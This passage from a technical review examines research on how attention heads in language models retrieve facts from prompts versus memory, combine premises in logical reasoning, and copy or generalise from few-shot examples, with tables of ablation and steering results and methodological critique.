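| Mistral, in-context | 12.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 | 45.9 |
| Gemma, in-context | 13.3 | 27.7 | 20.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama, parametric | 68.7 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 76.4 |
| Mistral, parametric | 67.6 | 72.9 | 75.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemma, parametric | 66.6 | 69.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Removing parametric heads improved grounding by seven or eight points at best, even with a prompt that already told the model to answer based on the text. But the conflict results come from the same dataset used to score the heads, and the researchers didn't compare the results with those from context-aware decoding, which had worked well on that dataset with an earlier Llama model.

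The effect on true answers was larger but less reliable. Llama's best recall in the table was 35.1%, still well below the 51.6% it reached without any passage. Mistral came within a point of its score without a passage. Removing 20 heads improved Gemma's score, but removing 100 left it lower than at the start.

Individual replies help explain this. When an altered passage named Jacques Cousteau as the writer of "Knockin' on Heaven's Door", Llama repeated the name. With its in-context heads removed, it gave a vague reply about the author of the lyrics without naming anyone.

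### Reading the question and fetching the answer

To find out what the in-context heads do, Kahardipraja and colleagues measured the relevance of each head's attention weights. For head $h$ and a token at position $j$, they added up the positive relevance of the attention that all later positions pay to that token:

$$\rho_j^h = \sum_i \max\big(R(a_{ij}^h \mid y),\, 0\big)$$

Adding $\rho_j^h$ over the words of the question gives a head's task score, and adding it over the answer's position in the passage gives its retrieval score. The researchers call the heads with the highest task scores "task heads" and those with the highest retrieval scores "retrieval heads". This retrieval score is a different test from the copy score of Wu and colleagues.

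Relevance to the question peaks in the middle layers and relevance to the answer peaks later, which suggests that the model works out what the question asks before it retrieves the answer. This may also explain why removing in-context heads hurts performance even when there is no passage, because the model still has to interpret the question. However, the groups don't overlap perfectly, and some of Gemma's task heads have parametric scores.

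### Transplanting what the heads carry

High relevance doesn't show what a head contributes, so the researchers moved head outputs from one prompt to another. This method builds on *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Todd, Li and colleagues gave a model several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites. They found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of the task. A function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs. Adding it to the residual stream of an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task without examples or instructions.

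Kahardipraja and colleagues use the term more loosely, to mean one head's output on one prompt, multiplied by a factor chosen on a small development set. To test task heads, they placed a question such as "At which date was he born?" after one person's biography and saved the heads' outputs at the last token. They then inserted these outputs at the end of another person's biography, which had no question after it, and at each token the model generated. If the heads encode the question, the model should state the second person's date of birth.

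For parametric heads, they took outputs from an unfinished statement about one person and inserted them into a question about another. For retrieval heads, they hid the title of a poem in a biography and forced the heads to attend to it. The control in each test made the same change to random heads. These are the recall scores, in per cent, with the control in brackets:

| Heads changed | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
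|---|---|---|---|
| Task heads | 94.8 (18.0) | 88.5 (9.5) | 88.0 (7.5) |
| Parametric heads | 38.8 (6.7) | 44.0 (13.0) | 34.8 (6.8) |
| Retrieval heads | 93.5 (15.9) | 97.0 (8.6) | 87.4 (3.9) |

The task heads give the clearest result. The inserted outputs came from a different biography, yet the model answered about the person in the new biography, so the heads must have carried the question and not its original answer. The effect was also specific, because each of the four questions tested usually produced the matching kind of fact. Using only the task heads that were also in-context heads worked less well, reducing Gemma's score for dates of birth from 99% to 22%.

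The new biography had no question after it, so the test doesn't show whether task heads can override a question. In Qwen2.5-7B, Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found that a function vector raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but success stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite.

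The token from which the vectors are taken may also matter. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tend to work only when taken from certain tokens, such as the colon before an answer. The biography questions ended with "A:", which is a favourable place to extract them. The same study could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3 models.

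The parametric test was harder because the prompt named a different person from the one whose information was inserted. In one successful case, the researchers took the heads' outputs from "John Backus was born in" and inserted them into a question about Helena Bonham Carter's occupation. Llama answered "computer scientist", Backus's occupation. The outputs evidently contained more information about Backus than the birthplace needed to complete the statement.

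Such transfers worked in fewer than half the cases, and success varied widely with the type of fact. When the statement and the question concerned the same type of fact, 50 parametric heads transferred 69% of occupations in Llama but only 13% of dates of birth. With 100 heads, the figure for dates rose to 37%. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspect that different parametric heads handle different kinds of knowledge, which fits Yu and colleagues' view that their memory head was specific to geography.

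The retrieval test used a very strong intervention. Before the softmax, the researchers added 5 to the heads' scores for the poem title's tokens and multiplied positive results by 1,000. Scores of 1.0 and 0.9 for two title tokens would become 6,000 and 5,900, so nearly all the attention would go to one token. The test shows that these heads can copy whatever text an experimenter selects, but not that they would attend to the right text without intervention, or that milder steering would be enough when the model's memory supplies a different answer.

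Task heads found using questions did not work for translation. A new search using the instruction "Translate into German" identified 15 heads that did. With these heads patched, Llama scored 31.5 when translating Spanish to French on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. It scored 33.2 with an ordinary instruction and 1.0 with random heads patched. Mistral scored 18.2 with its task heads patched and 29.2 with an instruction, and Gemma's output was too erratic to score. The search method may therefore work for a wider range of tasks than the heads it finds.

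### Detecting where an answer came from

Retrieval heads can also reveal whether an answer came from the passage, without any change to the model. For a candidate token $t$, Kahardipraja and colleagues apply logit attribution to each head. They use linear regression to find a weight $w_h$ for each head and combine the results:

$$s(t) = \sum_h w_h\, u_t \cdot \mathrm{LN}(W_O z^h)$$

Here $z^h$ is the head's mixture at the last position, LN is the model's normalisation step and $u_t$ is the token's output vector. The classifier attributes the answer to the passage if the score is above a chosen threshold. A classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity is called a probe.

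On NQ-Swap, this probe had an area under the curve, the chance that a random answer from the passage scores higher than a random answer from memory, of 95% for Llama, 98% for Mistral and 94% for Gemma. Weighting the heads' attention in the same way identified the exact source token in 97%, 96% and 84% of cases for the three models. A full AttnLRP pass identified it in 96% to 99% of cases but took more computation.

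Detecting an answer's source is much easier here than correcting the answer. The probe separates the two sources well in all three models, but removing parametric heads raised the share of answers taken from the passage by only seven or eight points. The probe works as long as the heads' activity differs between the two cases, whereas a change to the heads corrects the answer only if it outweighs everything else that supports the memorised one. Quirke found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-7B. A probe could easily read whether part of a calculation called for addition or subtraction, but adding the corresponding direction to the residual stream never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way.

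However, the probe's test was fairly easy. NQ-Swap's altered passages contain the substitute answer and usually not the true one, so a simple text search would probably separate many cases. The researchers also kept only examples where both answers were among the model's ten most likely tokens. They transferred their sets of heads to TriviaQA but didn't test the probe there.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, argue that such data doesn't separate the source of an answer from the way a model resolves a conflict. They built prompts with only one available source by removing a name from the passage if the model already knew it and leaving it in otherwise. They then trained a simple probe on the model's residual stream at each layer instead of on selected heads.

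At the first token of the answer, this probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights both sources equally. Classifiers that saw only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so wording alone explains some, but not most, of the result. Without retraining, the probe was right in 92% to nearly 100% of cases on SQuAD, where the model needed the passage, and on WebQuestions, where there was no passage.

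The probe could tell those two datasets apart just by detecting whether a passage was present, so Brink and colleagues added harder tests. When they paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, the probe still classified 92% of answers as coming from memory. Accuracy fell to 72% when an unrelated passage contained the correct answer. On ParaRel, a dataset adapted to contradict the model's memory, the probe scored between 0.77 and 0.81, better than an earlier probe trained on such conflicts.

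Knowing whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory helps to predict errors. When the model needed its memory, relying on an irrelevant passage raised the error rate by up to about 70% in relative terms. When it needed the passage, relying on memory raised the rate by about 30%. But many answers were wrong even when the model used the right source, and a probe that identifies only the source can't detect those errors.

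## Heads that copy and aggregate premises in logical reasoning

A model can take all its facts from the prompt and still answer wrongly because it combines them badly. Logic problems test for this by giving facts and rules in the prompt and asking whether a conclusion follows. The model has to choose the right premises (the statements it reasons from), copy them and join them in a workable order.

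Invented categories make it easier to test whether a model uses the premises in its prompt. If a prompt states that every rompus is a grimpus and that Max is a rompus, a model that concludes "Max is a grimpus" must have used the prompt, whereas a correct conclusion about whales and mammals could come from training. But a model that guesses "true" or "false" is still right about half the time, and a model that has seen solved examples may copy an invented word from one of them. Researchers therefore need to check the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

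### Ten sub-tasks in one chain of reasoning

In *How to think step-by-step*, an early study of the heads involved, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 7B six solved problems from PrOntoQA, a dataset that uses invented categories, followed by a new problem. For example, given that grimpuses are loud, rompuses are grimpuses and Max is a rompus, the model might have to work out whether Max is loud. It should write "Max is a rompus. Rompuses are grimpuses. Max is a grimpus. Grimpuses are loud. Max is loud."

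The researchers divided this chain into ten sub-tasks. In five, the model decides which subject to write next, such as "Max" or "Rompuses". In three, it completes a statement by copying from the prompt, such as writing "grimpuses" after "Rompuses are". In the other two, it infers something that no single premise states, such as "grimpus" after "Max is a".

They scored a head for copying by the attention it pays from the last position to the answer token:

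$$\text{score}_{\text{copy}} = a_{\text{end},\,\text{ans}}$$

If the model has written "Rompuses are" and a head puts 60% of its attention on "grimpuses", the head scores 0.6. Unlike Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, this score doesn't require the answer token to receive the most attention. Like other scores based only on attention, it doesn't measure the head's output.

For inference, they replaced all the heads' outputs at one token with average outputs, then restored one head at a time. A head's score is the share of the resulting change in the model's prediction that restoring the head reverses. Heads chosen this way worked for all ten sub-tasks, including the decisions and copies. Heads used for only one kind of sub-task could not do that sub-task on their own.

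On problems that the full model solved, Dutta and colleagues could remove between 475 and 663 of the 1,024 heads, depending on the sub-task, and keep at least 88% of the correct answers. That still left a large set of 361 to 549 heads. They removed heads with scores near the average because removing those with unusually low scores did as much harm as removing those with high ones, so the score does not simply rank heads by importance.

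### When heads start to follow the prompt

To see where in the model the prompt takes over from the pretraining prior, Dutta and colleagues defined a context-abidance score. At each token $s_i$ of a text $S$ with $N$ tokens, they took the head's output $h_i$ and found the token that it promotes most. The score is the share of positions where this promoted token follows $s_i$ somewhere in the text:

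$$c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,s_i \hat{s}_i \text{ occurs in } S\,\big], \qquad \hat{s}_i = \arg\max_t \; u_t \cdot h_i$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in the text "Rompus is grimpus. Max is rompus.", a head promotes "is" at "Rompus", "grimpus" at the first "is", and "Planck", which comes from the training data, at "Max". The head follows the text at two of these three positions.

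For every sub-task, scores were low in the first half of the model and rose after the 16th of its 32 blocks. All the heads that wrote the answer directly were also in block 16 or later. This agrees with the finding in *Memory vs. Context?* that a preference for the prompt or for memory is readable only in the second half of the layers.

The first half of the model also uses the prompt. Dutta and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify, from the residual streams of two invented words, whether the prompt linked them, denied the link or left them unrelated. On words it had not seen in training, the network was most accurate between blocks 10 and 15, so earlier heads must already have moved information between the words. These heads may produce output that later components use but that doesn't correspond to any next word. They would then get a low context-abidance score even though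 the model needs them.

The score can also overstate how well a head finds the right premise. A head that promotes "is" after a noun may only be following ordinary English grammar. At the first "is" in the example, "rompus" would count as well as "grimpus", even though "rompus" belongs to the statement about Max. A high score therefore shows only that a head repeats word pairs from the prompt.

Several heads usually wrote the same answer in parallel, some copying it from the question and others from the reasoning the model had already written. A few heads, mostly in the first half of the model, copied the word from a solved example, where it had a different role. The researchers warn that anyone who strengthens or weakens one of these routes has to take the others into account.

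These results cover one model from 2023, Llama-2 7B, on one kind of problem in a fixed format. The model got the whole chain right in only 35.9% of the problems, and the rules were very simple. Copying the right rule isn't enough when rules contain "and" or "or". *A Implies B* (2024) located two heads in layer 23 of another model that attend specifically to this connecting word and strongly affect the heads that decide the answer.

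### Anchor, aggregation and copy heads

Newer work moves from describing such heads to changing them. It builds on the prompt format in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025), which numbers every premise as "Rule1", "Rule2" and so on. Solved examples in the prompt show the model how to name the rule it applies at each step and keep a running list of known facts.

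On ProofWriter, a set of problems with rules such as "Rough things are blue", this format alone raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 78.7%. The model scored 60.0% when it answered directly and 57.8% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

The following year, *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) examined the attention in Qwen3-8B's last layer on one such solution and identified three patterns. In an anchor head, each token attends mainly to itself. In an aggregation head, many later tokens attend to one earlier token. In a copy head, each word of a repeated phrase attends to the matching word in the phrase's earlier occurrence.

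Suppose the model has derived "Gary is round" and repeats it in its list of known facts. The table shows which position each of the six words attends to. A dash means the head attends elsewhere.

| Word | Anchor head | Aggregation head | Copy head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gary | 1 | – | – |
| 2. is | 2 | – | – |
| 3. round | 3 | 3 | – |
| 4. Gary | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5. is | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6. round | 6 | 3 | 3 |

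The name "aggregation head" is a little misleading, because the pattern spreads one word's information to many positions. In work on few-shot examples, "aggregation" means gathering information from many positions into one.

On a grid with a row for each attending word and a column for each word attended to, anchor and copy heads produce diagonal lines and aggregation heads produce vertical ones. To find them automatically, Nguyen and colleagues set $H_{ij}$ to 1 if the attention weight $a_{ij}$ is above 0.04, and to 0 otherwise. The diagonal score is the share of marked cells whose lower-right neighbour is also marked:

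$$s_{\text{diagonal}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij} H_{i+1,\,j+1}}{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}}$$

The anchor head in the table has six marked cells, five of them with such a neighbour, so it scores 0.83. The copy head scores 2/3. A vertical score counts neighbours directly below in the same way, and the aggregation head gets 0.75. A horizontal score counts neighbours to the right. (The paper prints the formulas for vertical and horizontal lines the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

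The main version of the method selects every head with a diagonal score above 0.3, which is 7% to 20% of all heads. A second version selects aggregation heads, which have a vertical score above 0.6 and the other two scores below 0.3. These are usually 30% to 40% of all heads. Some of them may not spread premises, because an attention sink also produces a long vertical line.

The diagonal score is just as indirect. A head that looks back at an earlier copy of the current word and a head that retrieves the next word both produce diagonal lines, but only the second could supply the word the model writes. Nguyen and colleagues did not switch off individual heads to see what each one does.

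### Linking a rule's number to its content

The intervention is a form of attention steering. It makes each rule's tag, such as "Rule14", attend to the words of that rule and not to those of other rules. In the selected heads, the method adds a number $M_{ij}$ to the attention score $S_{ij}$ between tag $i$ and word $j$ before the softmax:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} c \cdot \text{median}(S) + b & \text{if word } j \text{ is in the tag's own rule} \\ -\infty & \text{if word } j \text{ is in another rule} \end{cases}$$

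By default, $c$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so the head's median score sets the size of the change. Suppose a tag has a score of 1 for a word in its own rule, 1 for a word in another rule and 3 for the first token of the prompt, and the head's median is 1. The softmax gives them 11%, 11% and 79% of the attention. The intervention raises the score for the tag's own rule to 2 and removes the other rule, which changes the shares to 27%, 0% and 73%. A negative median would instead lower the tag's attention to its own rule.

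The method changes attention only while the model reads the prompt, not while it writes its solution. In the prompt's list of rules, each tag comes before its rule, and the model can't attend to later text. If the attention being changed runs from the tag to the rule, a tag can attend to its own rule only where the prompt mentions the tag again, as the solved examples do. In the list for the new problem, the change can only stop a tag from attending to earlier rules. Any help with the new problem must therefore be fairly indirect, perhaps through clearer solved examples or less mixing between rules.

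Nguyen and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible, which is plausible for a single change made while the model processes the prompt, but they give no timings. Selecting the heads also requires each head's full matrix of attention weights, which grows with the square of the prompt's length.

### Accuracy before and after

The researchers tested Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, OLMo-2 32B and Phi-4, which has 14 billion. Besides ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, they used Logical Deduction, where the model works out the order of several objects, and FOLIO, where experts wrote the rules to resemble real-world knowledge. These are the accuracies with the numbered-rule prompt, before and after the intervention, in per cent:

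| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | Logical Deduction | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.7 → 82.5 | 99.2 → 99.4 | 88.0 → 89.7 | 69.6 → 71.1 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 65.0 → 67.5 | 92.6 → 93.0 | 51.3 → 54.3 | 64.2 → 64.2 |
| Phi-4 | 76.3 → 76.3 | 99.4 → 99.0 | 91.7 → 92.3 | 70.6 → 72.1 |

The average gain is a little over one point. The paper shows the result for Qwen3-8B only in a chart. The method also improved most results with a shorter version of the prompt, including small gains on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest of these gains were about four points, for Qwen3-32B on PrOntoQA and FOLIO.

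The test sets are small enough to make these gains uncertain. The 2.8-point improvement on ProofWriter is a net gain of 17 questions out of 600. The paper reports only the totals, not how many answers changed in each direction. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if 17 answers became correct and none became wrong, but quite plausible if 60 became correct and 43 became wrong.

The prompt format matters far more than the intervention on the heads. The format raised Qwen3-8B's ProofWriter score about 21 points above ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while the largest gain from the intervention in the table is 3 points. On ProofWriter, Qwen3-32B with the intervention matched the best GPT-4 system in the comparison, which splits the reasoning into several prompts, but GPT-4 dates from 2023.

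It is also unclear whether the choice of heads matters. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the method on the same number of randomly chosen heads. They did apply it to aggregation heads and to all heads at once, and both alternatives also beat the unmodified model in Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 32B. They prefer anchor and copy heads because the gains were more consistent across models. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a random control and reports that removing heads chosen by causal tests hurt performance on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA much more than removing random ones. But that paper removed heads and chose them differently, so its result doesn't show whether Nguyen and colleagues' method would work as well on random heads.

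### Does higher accuracy mean less reliance on memory?

Most of the improvements the paper illustrates come from choosing the right rule or applying it properly. A model can get better at this without relying less on memory, so these gains don't necessarily show a shift from the pretraining prior to the prompt. The paper describes the method as using "prior knowledge", but this means the researchers' knowledge of which tag belongs to which rule, not the model's.

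Accuracy can rise because a model relies more on memory. On FOLIO, Qwen3-14B scored 74.0% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 65.2% with the numbered-rule prompt. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues attributed the difference to outside facts that helped the ordinary method. In a problem about the tennis player Djokovic, for example, the model added that he is famous and an athlete, which the premises did not state. The later gains on FOLIO could therefore come from better use of the premises or of memory.

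A direct test needs premises that contradict common knowledge, with believable and unbelievable conclusions of the same form. For example, "All fish have lungs" and "All whales are fish" imply that all whales have lungs, which happens to be true. Replacing "lungs" with "feathers" gives an equally valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. Changing the second premise to "All fish are whales" makes both arguments invalid.

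A model that reasons only from the premises should accept both valid arguments and reject both invalid ones. Reliance on memory would appear as a belief gap, meaning that the model accepts believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones. These invented figures, in per cent, show how often a model accepts each kind of conclusion and why accuracy can't reveal the gap:

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Accuracy | Belief gap |
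|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95 | 75 | 45 | 15 | 77.5 | 25 |
| Better logic only | 98 | 78 | 42 | 12 | 80.5 | 25 |
| Less reliance on memory | 93 | 83 | 39 | 15 | 80.5 | 17 |

Nguyen and colleagues did not run this test, although other researchers have steered models against belief bias in syllogisms (short arguments of this kind). Dutta and colleagues included problems with false premises about real categories, such as carnivores being spicy, but used them mainly to compute the average outputs needed to switch heads off. Llama-2 7B solved 52.5% of these problems and 35.9% of those with invented words. Invented words may be harder to handle, so the difference doesn't measure the influence of memory either.

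A model that has learned a general way of reasoning may still show a belief gap. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) identified a set of components that models need for syllogisms and that works across subjects, but they found that world knowledge from pretraining can still contaminate its conclusions.

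## Heads that copy from few-shot examples and heads that combine them

A few-shot prompt gives a model several solved examples of a task followed by a new case, usually without stating the rule. Given "France: Paris, Canada: Ottawa, Japan:", the model has to infer that the task is to name the capital, then answer "Tokyo". If it answers "Ottawa", it has still used the prompt, because it gives a capital city in the right format, but it has copied an earlier answer instead of applying the rule.

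Memory and evidence work together in this example. The solved cases show which question to answer, and the training data supplies "Tokyo".

### How examples inform one another

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced how Gemma-2 2B gets from the few-shot examples to its answer on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense and naming an athlete's sport.

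Their method tests which positions in the prompt need to read which others. To cut the connection from an earlier position to a later one, they gave the later position keys and values from a prompt of random words in place of the earlier position's own. They did this in every head and layer at once, while all other positions still read the originals.

They started from a simple hypothesis suggested by earlier work. Each example's answer reads its own input, and the final position, where the model predicts, reads all those answers and the new input. The model would then process every example separately and combine the results at the end. Bakalova and colleagues tested this by cutting all other connections between positions. They then restored connections between examples, so that inputs could read earlier inputs and answers could read earlier answers. With ten examples in the prompt, the accuracies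 were as follows, in per cent:

| Task | Full model | Examples processed separately | With connections between examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 |
| Athlete's sport | 91 | 80 | 87 |
| Country's capital | 88 | 41 | 80 |
| Capitalising | 99 | 55 | 97 |

Processing each example separately is nearly enough for copying and the past tense, but not for capital cities or capitalising. In the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, performance on capitalising fell even further without connections between examples, to 16% and 34%. Performance on capital cities fell much less in these models, to 78% and 80%.

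The chosen connections recover at least 90% of the full model's accuracy with ten examples, but not at every prompt length. With five examples, Gemma-2 2B scored 66% on capital cities using only these connections, compared with 85% for the full model. Each task had only 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

A gradient-based search then identified the heads involved. Information passes between examples mainly in the lower half of the layers, and most of the heads that gather it at the final position are in the middle and upper layers. Four heads (12.1, 13.4, 14.0 and 14.1) gather this information in all five tasks. For every task, they are also among the ten strongest function-vector heads, whose outputs can make a model perform a task without examples. In three of the tasks, head 12.1 also carries information between examples.

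The final position seems to receive the rule rather than the particular words. When the researchers replaced the information it received from the examples with information from other valid examples, such as different countries with their capitals, the model still answered correctly. Mismatched pairs such as "France: London" made the model fail on four of the five tasks. The exception was the sport task, where it was enough that the examples paired athletes with sports.

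These heads also don't choose examples by their similarity to the new case, the way one might expect an induction head to. Swapping their keys or queries for those from other prompts of the same task barely changed accuracy.

Connections between examples became more important when the examples were ambiguous. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same form in the past tense, so "put: put" could illustrate either the past tense or copying. With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model scored 95%, but it scored 56% when the examples were processed separately, mostly because it copied the new verb. Adding connections between neighbouring examples raised this to 68%, and a larger set of connections that included the separators between words raised it to 90%.

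To see how the model resolves the ambiguity, Bakalova and colleagues changed the information that the final position read from one group of examples at a time. Changing the information from the ambiguous examples made no significant difference. When they replaced the information from the three clear examples with information from a prompt in which all ten examples were clear, accuracy fell from 90% to 46%. The clear examples can apparently outweigh the ambiguous ones only if their representations include information that ambiguous examples are present.

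### Silencing the heads that copy

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built prompts in which copying and applying a rule lead to different answers, a direct comparison that the experiments on Gemma don't make. In one prompt, "small" adds the ending -il to a made-up word, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt gives examples of each ending and of three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", then asks for "big many wug". Combining the endings gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the last ending from the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

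Yang and colleagues measure the model's preference as a margin:

$$m = \ln p(\text{correct}) - \ln p(\text{copied})$$

The margin is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so each additional nat multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the copied one by about 2.7. At 2 nats, the correct answer is 7.4 times as likely as the copied one, and at −2 nats, the copied answer is 7.4 times as likely.

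Of the 17 models tested, six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, and eight gave it at most 30%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B gave the copied answer 80% and Qwen3-1.7B gave it 9%.

Blocking the answer position from attending to a single part of the prompt could reverse the model's preference. In Pythia-2.8B, blocking the ending in the closest example moved the margin from −2.1 to +2.6 nats. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the word for the requested value ("many" in the example) moved the margin from +8.9 to −1.5 nats.

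Yang and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by using logit attribution to select the five that contributed most to each answer. Silencing the copy-favouring heads raised the margin by 0.7 to 2.0 nats in Pythia-1.4B, Qwen3-1.7B and several checkpoints (saved stages of training) of OLMo-2-7B. This multiplies the odds of the correct answer by roughly two to seven. In Qwen3-8B, it raised the margin by only 0.06 nats, no more than silencing random heads did. The odds in that model already favoured the correct answer by several thousand to one, so there may have been little copying left to remove. Silencing the correct-favouring heads lowered the margin by 0.4 to 1.2 nats.

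These figures average two rounds. The researchers chose heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, then swapped the sets for the second round. In Pythia-1.4B and the final OLMo-2-7B, silencing the copy-favouring heads had a clearly larger effect than silencing random heads in only one of the two rounds. No set of five heads accounted for half the effect of blocking the corresponding words in both rounds, so much of the behaviour must depend on other components.

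Copy-favouring heads stay active even as their influence on the answer declines. In OLMo-2-7B, the requested value began to influence the answer more than the closest example's ending between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. Yet silencing the copy-favouring heads had as large an effect at 1,049 billion tokens as at 168 billion. The model still couldn't combine the endings reliably at 1,049 billion tokens; its accuracy in choosing among four candidates didn't pass chance until about 1.5 trillion. Qwen3-1.7B provides better evidence that copying heads remain active in a model that has learned to combine endings. It ranks the correct form first on 86% of prompts, and silencing its copy-favouring heads still raises the margin.

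Logit attribution seems to underestimate these heads' effect. In OLMo-2-7B, their direct contribution to the copied answer had fallen below 0.1 nats by 336 billion training tokens, but silencing them had a far larger effect. They probably act largely through later components.

Reducing copying doesn't enable a model to build the right answer. Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of 16 induction heads in Pythia-2.8B with outputs from other prompts. When they supplied the word up to its last ending, the model chose the correct ending 49% of the time, up from 18%. When it had to write the whole word itself, accuracy rose only from 5% to 11%, and it became worse at producing combinations that the prompt had already shown. In tests on thirteen models, scaling the outputs of selected heads worked no better than scaling those of random heads.

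Further training with a penalty on attention gave the same result. In SmolLM2-360M, the penalty cut ten copy-favouring heads' attention to the closest ending from about 0.3 to below 0.01, but the model still never wrote the missing form. Training on the task itself worked much better. When documents that define and combine endings made up 3% of the additional training text, the larger SmolLM2-1.7B wrote the correct form 99% of the time, compared with about 1% after training on ordinary text. It did not improve significantly on five other tests of combining or applying rules from the prompt, so it may have learned only this kind of exercise.

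### One wrong example among several

In Yang and colleagues' prompts, all the examples follow the same rule. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, made one example contradict the rest. In their arithmetic task, "8 ? 6 = 14", "3 ? 5 = 8" and "9 ? 4 = 13" show that the question mark stands for addition, but "7 ? 2 = 5" suggests subtraction. The model must calculate "6 ? 3". In another task, an invented word means "purple" in three examples and "blue" in one.

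Across two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models, one wrong example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points, and by up to 58. It still lowered accuracy when correct examples outnumbered it seven to one. When the wrong example turned a correct arithmetic answer into an incorrect one, Qwen3-4B had used that example's operation 81% of the time, compared with about half the time if it had chosen at random between the task's two incorrect operations.

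Jiao and colleagues describe two groups of heads. Those they call vulnerability heads attend strongly to one example and change their output a great deal when that example is wrong. For head $h$ and example $p$, the score is essentially

$$V_p(h) = A_p(h)\,\frac{\lVert o_{\text{wrong}} - o_{\text{clean}}\rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

Here $A_p(h)$ is the head's average attention to the example's tokens, and $o$ is its output with the wrong or the original example. A head with an average attention of 0.2 whose output changes by half its original length scores 0.1. High-scoring heads are mostly in the early and middle layers.

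The other group, susceptible heads, are in late layers and shift towards the wrong operation when one example is wrong. The researchers used logit attribution to measure how much more strongly each head supports the correct operation than the wrong one. A head's score is how far that lead falls when one example is wrong, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 gives a score of 0.5.

Ablating either group usually improved accuracy on prompts with a wrong example. These are the relative changes on the arithmetic task after removing ten heads, in per cent:

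| Model | Early heads | Late heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.5 | +8.2 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.6 | +1.9 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +8.2 | +1.3 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.0 | +1.4 | −4.9 |

The paper's claimed improvements of over 10% are its best results, which came from removing five late heads in Qwen3-0.6B or eight early heads in Llama-3.2-3B. The changes are relative, so an 8.5% gain on an accuracy of 70% is about six percentage points. Several of the smaller gains are no larger than their margins of error. The comparison with random heads is more convincing, because removing ten random heads made every model worse. The paper doesn't report whether removing the selected heads makes answers worse when all the examples are correct.

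Early heads also affect the late ones. In Qwen3-4B, removing the early heads made late heads such as 30.29 and 31.5 less susceptible to the wrong example, and this effect was significantly larger than that of removing random heads.

The late heads appear to be more general than the early ones. In Qwen3-4B, arithmetic and invented words shared 10 of their top 20 late heads, but only 4 of their top 20 early heads. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average. Removing the ten late heads chosen on invented words improved arithmetic by an average of 3.80% across the four models, compared with about 3.2% for the late heads chosen on arithmetic itself. Choosing heads on the target task therefore brought no visible advantage. However, both tasks ask the model to infer a very simple rule, and may have more in common than most few-shot tasks.

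### Training with little incentive to copy

Olsson and colleagues suggested that copying and in-context learning are closely linked, because induction heads appear at the same point in training as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. Switching heads off in a finished model can't show whether the model needed to learn copying before it could learn from examples. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by changing the training.

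Their method, Hapax, ignores the model's prediction error wherever a token completes a pair that has already occurred in the same text. If an article mentions "prime minister" twice, the second "minister" doesn't count. With $U$ as the set of remaining positions, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Hapax keeps repeated tokens in the model's input but leaves them out of the loss. Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

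By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The reduced amount of training signal doesn't explain this drop. After 5,000 steps, a control model that ignored the same number of positions, chosen at random, repeated 93.5% of sequences correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

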